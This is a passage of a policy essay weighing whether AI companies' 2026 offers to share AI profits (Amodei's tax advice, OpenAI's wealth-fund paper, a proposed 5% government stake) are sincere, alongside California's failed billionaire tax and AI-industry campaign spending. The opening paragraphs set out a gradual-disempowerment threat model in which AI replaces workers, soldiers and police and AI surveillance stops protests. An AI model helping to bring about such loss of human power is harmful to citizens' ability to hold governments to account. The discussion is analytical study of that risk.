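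*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they depend on citizens to do the economy's work, pay taxes and staff the army, the police and the civil service. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant them rights. This dependence may matter more than elections, though it is harder to notice because no government has ever been without it.

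AI could take over each of these roles. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education or health. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live off oil or other resources and can often ignore the public because they don't need its taxes. Unions would lose leverage, and companies could spend their growing wealth to influence policy. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and advised the politicians who voted on them.

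Automated police and soldiers would make the biggest difference to the kind of pressure that worked in the 1930s. The Flint strikers won partly because Governor Murphy wouldn't use the National Guard against them. Guardsmen can also refuse orders, which a government-controlled machine can't be expected to do. AI surveillance could also let officials stop a protest before it grew, removing the threat central to Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Acemoglu told Angelo that if the country keeps destroying jobs and creating inequality, "U.S. democracy is not going to survive."

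The New Deal gives some reason to doubt that dependence on labor matters more than votes. Southern landowners badly needed Black sharecroppers' work, but most of those workers couldn't vote, and Congress left them out of its main labor and insurance laws. Retired people did no work the economy needed, but they voted and got pensions. Needing people's labor can be a reason to control them as well as to serve them. This comparison doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, since the government that paid the pensions still relied on millions of younger workers.

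*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will advance without interruption while people gradually lose power. Voters could interrupt that progress, as some towns are trying to do. But AI has advanced quickly so far, and a government worried about falling behind China would be reluctant to slow it down.

Norway is a better reply to the worry that concentrated ownership could endanger democracy. Autor and Kausik share that worry, but they point out that Norway is rich in oil and still democratic. It puts its oil profits into a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway isn't a test of full automation. It also had free elections, strong unions and a powerful Labor Party for decades before companies found oil there in the 1960s. Norwegians could therefore claim a share of the money when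 it arrived, unlike the citizens of many other oil states.

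## What have AI company leaders and the very rich offered, and what have they resisted?

Americans have less control over AI profits than Norwegians had over their oil money, but in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies said the public should get a share. Neither company has made a binding commitment to pay a tax or hand over stock. In November, Californians voted on a tax that would have taken 5 percent of billionaires' wealth, and some of the richest people in technology funded a huge campaign against it. Most of these funders were not the people making the offers, so the campaign is weak evidence about whether the offers are sincere.

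### Amodei's advice to billionaires

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that displaced workers will struggle to move to similar jobs because AI will be learning those jobs too. He concludes that the government will have to levy progressive taxes on the rich in general or on AI companies in particular.

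Amodei thinks extreme inequality morally justifies such taxes. He also argues that the world's billionaires have a practical reason to support a good tax, because otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". He is asking for strategic support, much as Henry Harriman did when he advised employers about Social Security in 1935. The members of Harriman's own Chamber of Commerce rejected that advice.

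Amodei doesn't explain in the essay what a good tax would look like or give a rate, and he lists "poorly designed wealth taxes" among the proposals he says wouldn't address the real problems. He is more specific about giving. All of Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and employees have pledged company shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic has promised to match. These pledges are firmer than a call for taxes, but they let donors, rather than voters and Congress, decide how the money is spent.

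Anthropic published policy ideas in October 2025. According to Hall's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, they included public wealth funds, taxes on computing power and help for displaced workers modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. Anthropic would pay a tax on computing power directly, though it might pass part of it on to customers. Publishing the idea didn't commit the company to supporting such a tax in Congress.

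### OpenAI's paper

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper comparing the arrival of AI to earlier industrial change. In a passage that Gardels reprints in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the company says the Progressive Era (the period of reform before the First World War) and the New Deal "helped modernize the social contract".

OpenAI's most ambitious proposal is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to every citizen. The company also suggests raising taxes on capital, mentioning capital gains "at the top", corporate income, "sustained AI-driven returns" and possibly automated labor (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*).

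Another proposal is for employers and unions to test a 32-hour week without cutting pay or output, which would require people who used to work 40 hours to produce 25 percent more per hour. If AI made that possible, the employer could instead get the same output from a fifth fewer workers, so choosing the shorter week would share the gains with workers.

OpenAI also wants unemployment benefits and other help to expand automatically when measures of job loss pass set thresholds. It doesn't specify the thresholds or who would pay.

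On the web page introducing its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It also announces research grants of up to $100,000, along with up to $1 million in credits for using its own models. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has separately committed $250 million, about 0.2 percent of the roughly $130 billion that the foundation's shares in OpenAI were worth in October 2025.

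OpenAI used to be bound by a stronger promise. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares. If OpenAI does moderately well, the nonprofit may get more from those shares than it would have under the cap. But it would have received much more under the cap if AI made the company enormously profitable, which is the situation the proposed wealth fund is meant for.

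### Five percent for the government

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. The company wanted other American AI companies to do the same, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *FT*, a Norwegian summary, adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea with President Trump. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. The deal might need an act of Congress.

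OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion, so a 5 percent stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each person would get about $5 a year. Senator Sanders wants the stake to be 50 percent.

Altman's 2021 proposal was much larger. As Gardels describes it, companies above a certain size would pay an annual tax of 2.5 percent of their market value, payable in shares. After two years a company would have handed over about as much as under the 2026 proposal, and after ten years the public would own about 22 percent of the company.

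The timing of the 2026 talks suggests other motives too. A week before the report, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its newest model at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and points out that a government that owned shares would have a financial interest in decisions about limiting a model's release. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Trump had his own reasons for interest and had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

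| Offer | Who would pay | How much | What binds the company or donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's progressive tax | The rich or AI companies | Not stated | Nothing |
| Donations by Anthropic's founders | The founders | 80% of their wealth | A public pledge |
| Anthropic's tax on computing power | AI companies, and perhaps their customers | Not settled | Nothing |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | For AI companies and policymakers to decide | Not stated | Nothing |
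| OpenAI's taxes on capital and automated labor | Investors and companies | Not stated | Nothing |
| OpenAI's 32-hour-week tests | Employers, with some incentive to take part | Full weekly pay for 32 hours | Nothing |
| OpenAI's automatic safety net | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing |
| OpenAI's research grants | OpenAI | Up to $100,000 each, plus credits | A public announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation's commitment | The foundation | $250 million | A public commitment |
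| Government stake in OpenAI | OpenAI's shareholders | 5%, or about $43 billion | Nothing, as of the July talks |

### The objection that nobody offered the New Deal

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, an essay published the same day as OpenAI's paper, argues that the company has the history backwards. Workers forced the New Deal on industry after decades in which company guards, police and soldiers had killed strikers. Industry didn't help design it in workshops. The essay also complains that OpenAI commits itself to almost nothing. Norway's fund works because the country taxes oil profits at about 78 percent, and Alaska's constitution reserves a quarter of its mineral royalties for its fund, but OpenAI's paper contains no such formula.

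This account is right about the Wagner Act, which employers fought in Congress, in court and at their plants. It overstates the case in calling Social Security the least that business could offer to prevent an armed revolution. Business as a whole did not offer it, though a few executives wanted federal pensions because their companies' pensions had become too expensive.

The essay makes a better point about power at work. OpenAI's paper proposes giving employees "a formal way to collaborate with management", but it uses the word "union" only once and never mentions collective bargaining. Employers in the late 1940s were much more willing to share money than authority. OpenAI's paper follows the same pattern, since nearly everything it proposes is money, time off or services.

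A harsher criticism in Tech Policy Press calls the paper a "policymercial", or marketing copy presented as policy. That seems fair for the section on helping displaced workers start businesses with AI, which states no role for the government and would bring OpenAI customers. It is less fair for the proposed taxes on capital, which would cost OpenAI and its investors money if Congress passed them.

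### Hall's case against a settlement in advance

Hall agrees that American social contracts have come out of conflict, but he also thinks early offers fail for reasons that don't depend on history. One is that they lack legitimacy, because the companies causing the disruption are proposing terms that would preserve their own position, and the people who will lose their jobs haven't organized yet and can't reply. Hall compares the proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. When those people organize, they may take what is offered and ask for more.

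He also thinks that after mass layoffs, voters would demand bans on AI in some industries, a worker veto over automation and much higher taxes than the companies have proposed. A 32-hour week and a wealth fund would then look too small. Nobody can test this yet, because unemployment is close to 4 percent. The California vote shows only that a harsh tax can fail in a heavily Democratic state while most people still have jobs.

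Hall would prefer the companies to publish data on how AI is affecting jobs and to accept binding triggers. Each company would commit in advance that, if unemployment rose by a certain amount, it would share profits and compensate people who lost their jobs. OpenAI's triggers would instead bind the government to spend.

Such a promise is cheaper to make before anyone knows what will happen. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 20 percent chance of mass job loss. Promising a 5 percent stake only in that case would cost it an expected $8.5 billion at the July valuation, compared with $43 billion for giving the stake away now. If a company publicly predicted mass job loss but refused to sign, that would suggest it doubted its prediction or was unwilling to pay. But the trigger would have to be in a law or an enforceable contract. Employers ignored section 7(a) because it carried no penalty, and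 companies could ignore a voluntary pledge for the same reason.

### What early offers are good for

Gardels accepts that OpenAI is probably serving its own interests but still finds its proposals more comprehensive than anything from Congress. He wants politicians to take them over and turn them into policy that serves the general interest, which is a reasonable way to use them. Hall thinks that governments in a crisis adopt whatever ideas are available, so good ones have to be ready years ahead. The New Deal supports his view, because Wisconsin economists had already worked out the tax credit that Congress used for unemployment insurance, and pension experts had already worked on railroad pensions.

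Public offers may also make later opposition harder. If Congress considers taxing AI profits, supporters can quote OpenAI's paper to any company that calls the tax unworkable. Wealthy individuals have said similar things. Fortune (2026) reports that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, expects income to shift dramatically from labor to capital. Angelo writes that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, thinks the government should have the power to block layoffs caused by AI. Dimon's suggestion is unusual because it would limit employers' authority as well as cost them money.

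Offering concessions early may also serve the companies. Employers in 1935 counted on the Supreme Court to strike down the Wagner Act and missed their chance to bargain for a milder law. The best argument for Amodei's advice is that AI companies could make the same mistake. But that argument will persuade the people who would pay only if they expect to lose, and in California they had good reason to expect to win.

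### Propositions 40 and 42

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of anyone with more than $1 billion who lived in California on January 1, 2026. Around 200 people would have owed it. The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West sponsored the measure to make up for federal cuts. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care and the rest to education and food assistance. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, while the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office estimated "tens of billions".

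*Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026) reports that wealthy opponents of California's billionaire tax gave $378.4 million, compared with $33.5 million for the supporters. The larger figure includes money for two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42. *California Voters Reject Billionaire Tax After Tech-Backed Opposition* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Guardian estimate of nearly $425 million. Business also paid for the 1934 campaign against Upton Sinclair in California, but the money in 2026 came from a few people with a direct stake in the result.

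Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave about $102 million. He would have owed around $13 billion if the tax passed and the state still counted him as a resident. On those figures, the donation would have paid for itself if it lowered the tax's chance of passing by one percentage point. Brin has compared the tax to the Soviet socialism that his family fled when he was a child.

Voters rejected Proposition 40, with about 52 percent against, and narrowly passed Proposition 42, which amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax* (Wallace, 2026) explains that Propositions 41 and 42 were also a backup, because either could have voided Proposition 40, had it passed, by winning more votes.

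Only another ballot measure can undo Proposition 42. Congress could still tax wealth, but California probably couldn't copy Altman's plan for a yearly tax paid in shares, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered there.

### Was it a bad tax?

Opposition to the tax went well beyond billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it and endorsed Proposition 42 (Hwang, 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). Planned Parenthood's California organization and the California Teachers Association also opposed the tax, and San Francisco's Democratic Party committee voted 17 to 4 against it. The state Democratic Party, Senator Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna supported it.

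Newsom and his allies argued that one payment couldn't fix a yearly shortfall, and that billionaires would leave and take their income taxes with them. The first argument is strong, but the second depends on how many would leave. Academics who helped write the measure estimate that California's billionaires pay about $3 billion a year in state income tax, while economists at the conservative Hoover Institution put it at up to $5.8 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected departures to cost less than $1 billion a year.

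Even $30 billion from the tax would have covered 30 years of losses at $1 billion a year, but only about five years if every billionaire left and Hoover's highest figure was right. Moving after January 2026 wouldn't have let anyone escape the tax, so the main reason to leave would have been fear of another one. Brin and Larry Page, Google's other founder, were cutting ties with California by January, before the vote. Leaving was a use of structural power, but it gave them less to threaten the state with afterward, and Brin also relied on campaign money.

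In June the union offered a compromise that would cut the rate to 2 percent, but Newsom's office replied that the tax was still fundamentally flawed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). This was an obvious moment for opponents to propose what Amodei calls a good version, if they wanted one.

Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. Californians indefinitely extended a higher tax rate on individual incomes above about $371,000 to pay for education. Washington voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved an 8.4 percent rate above the same threshold. ABC News notes that spending on the Washington and Colorado measures was tiny by comparison.

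These results don't settle why Proposition 40 lost. It was the only one of these measures to tax wealth, and it faced by far the most expensive opposition. That spending and a popular party's governor urging its voters to vote no probably both mattered in a race decided by about four or five points. Whether a tax falls on wealth or income matters a great deal to billionaires, because most of their fortune is in shares that produce little taxable income until they sell them.

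### Money for candidates

AI executives and investors also spend on elections to Congress and state legislatures. In August 2025 several of them launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns). It started with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports light national rules for AI and opposes stricter state laws.

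One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Hall considers Bores's AI platform significantly milder than the ideas that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Brockman, a senior OpenAI executive, was therefore helping to fund a campaign against a candidate who asked less of AI companies than OpenAI had proposed in its own paper. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's offer to share is insincere, since the super PAC opposed Bores over safety rules and Brockman gave his own money. But a member of Congress considering a tax on AI companies would have good reason to worry about becoming a target too.

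Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A month earlier, Amodei had written that the company tried to be "a policy actor and not a political one". The donation shows that Anthropic will spend money to support its position on regulation, but it gives little indication of whether the company would pay higher taxes.

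### Who wants to share?

Brin's preference is the easiest to identify. He opposed the tax, paid to defeat it and helped pass a ban on similar ones. He made no apparent concession, and so far the outcome contradicts Amodei's claim that billionaires who refuse a good tax will inevitably get a bad one. Amodei's prediction could still come true, because the union plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find the money for health care.

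Newsom's motives are harder to judge. He says he supports a national tax on billionaires, which makes sense because moving to Nevada to avoid a state tax is much easier than escaping a federal one. But he could have opposed Proposition 40 without endorsing a ban on future state wealth taxes. Supporting a national tax also carries little political risk for him while Republicans control the White House. If he campaigns for a specific bill when it has a chance of passing, his preference for a national tax is probably genuine.

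Amodei probably does want higher taxes on people like himself. He gives a moral reason for them, and he pledged most of his fortune when nobody was about to take it. It is uncertain whether he would accept a tax that he hadn't helped design. If Anthropic publicly supported a bill with a specific rate on AI companies, that would be good evidence that he would. Lobbying records would be better evidence, because they could show whether the company was trying to weaken the same bill.

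Altman's record is mixed. In 2021, he proposed a large yearly tax paid in shares, when OpenAI was much smaller and under little political pressure. That suggests genuine interest, though the tax would also have cost him much less then. OpenAI has since lifted its profit cap, and the stake it discussed in 2026 was smaller, came during a dispute over releasing its models and depended partly on whether its competitors would join in. OpenAI's internal messages about the stake could be as revealing as Robert Lund's private talk to employers in 1934. OpenAI could also show its commitment publicly by putting shares in an independent public fund without waiting for Congress, and keeping them there after the government stopped holding up its models.
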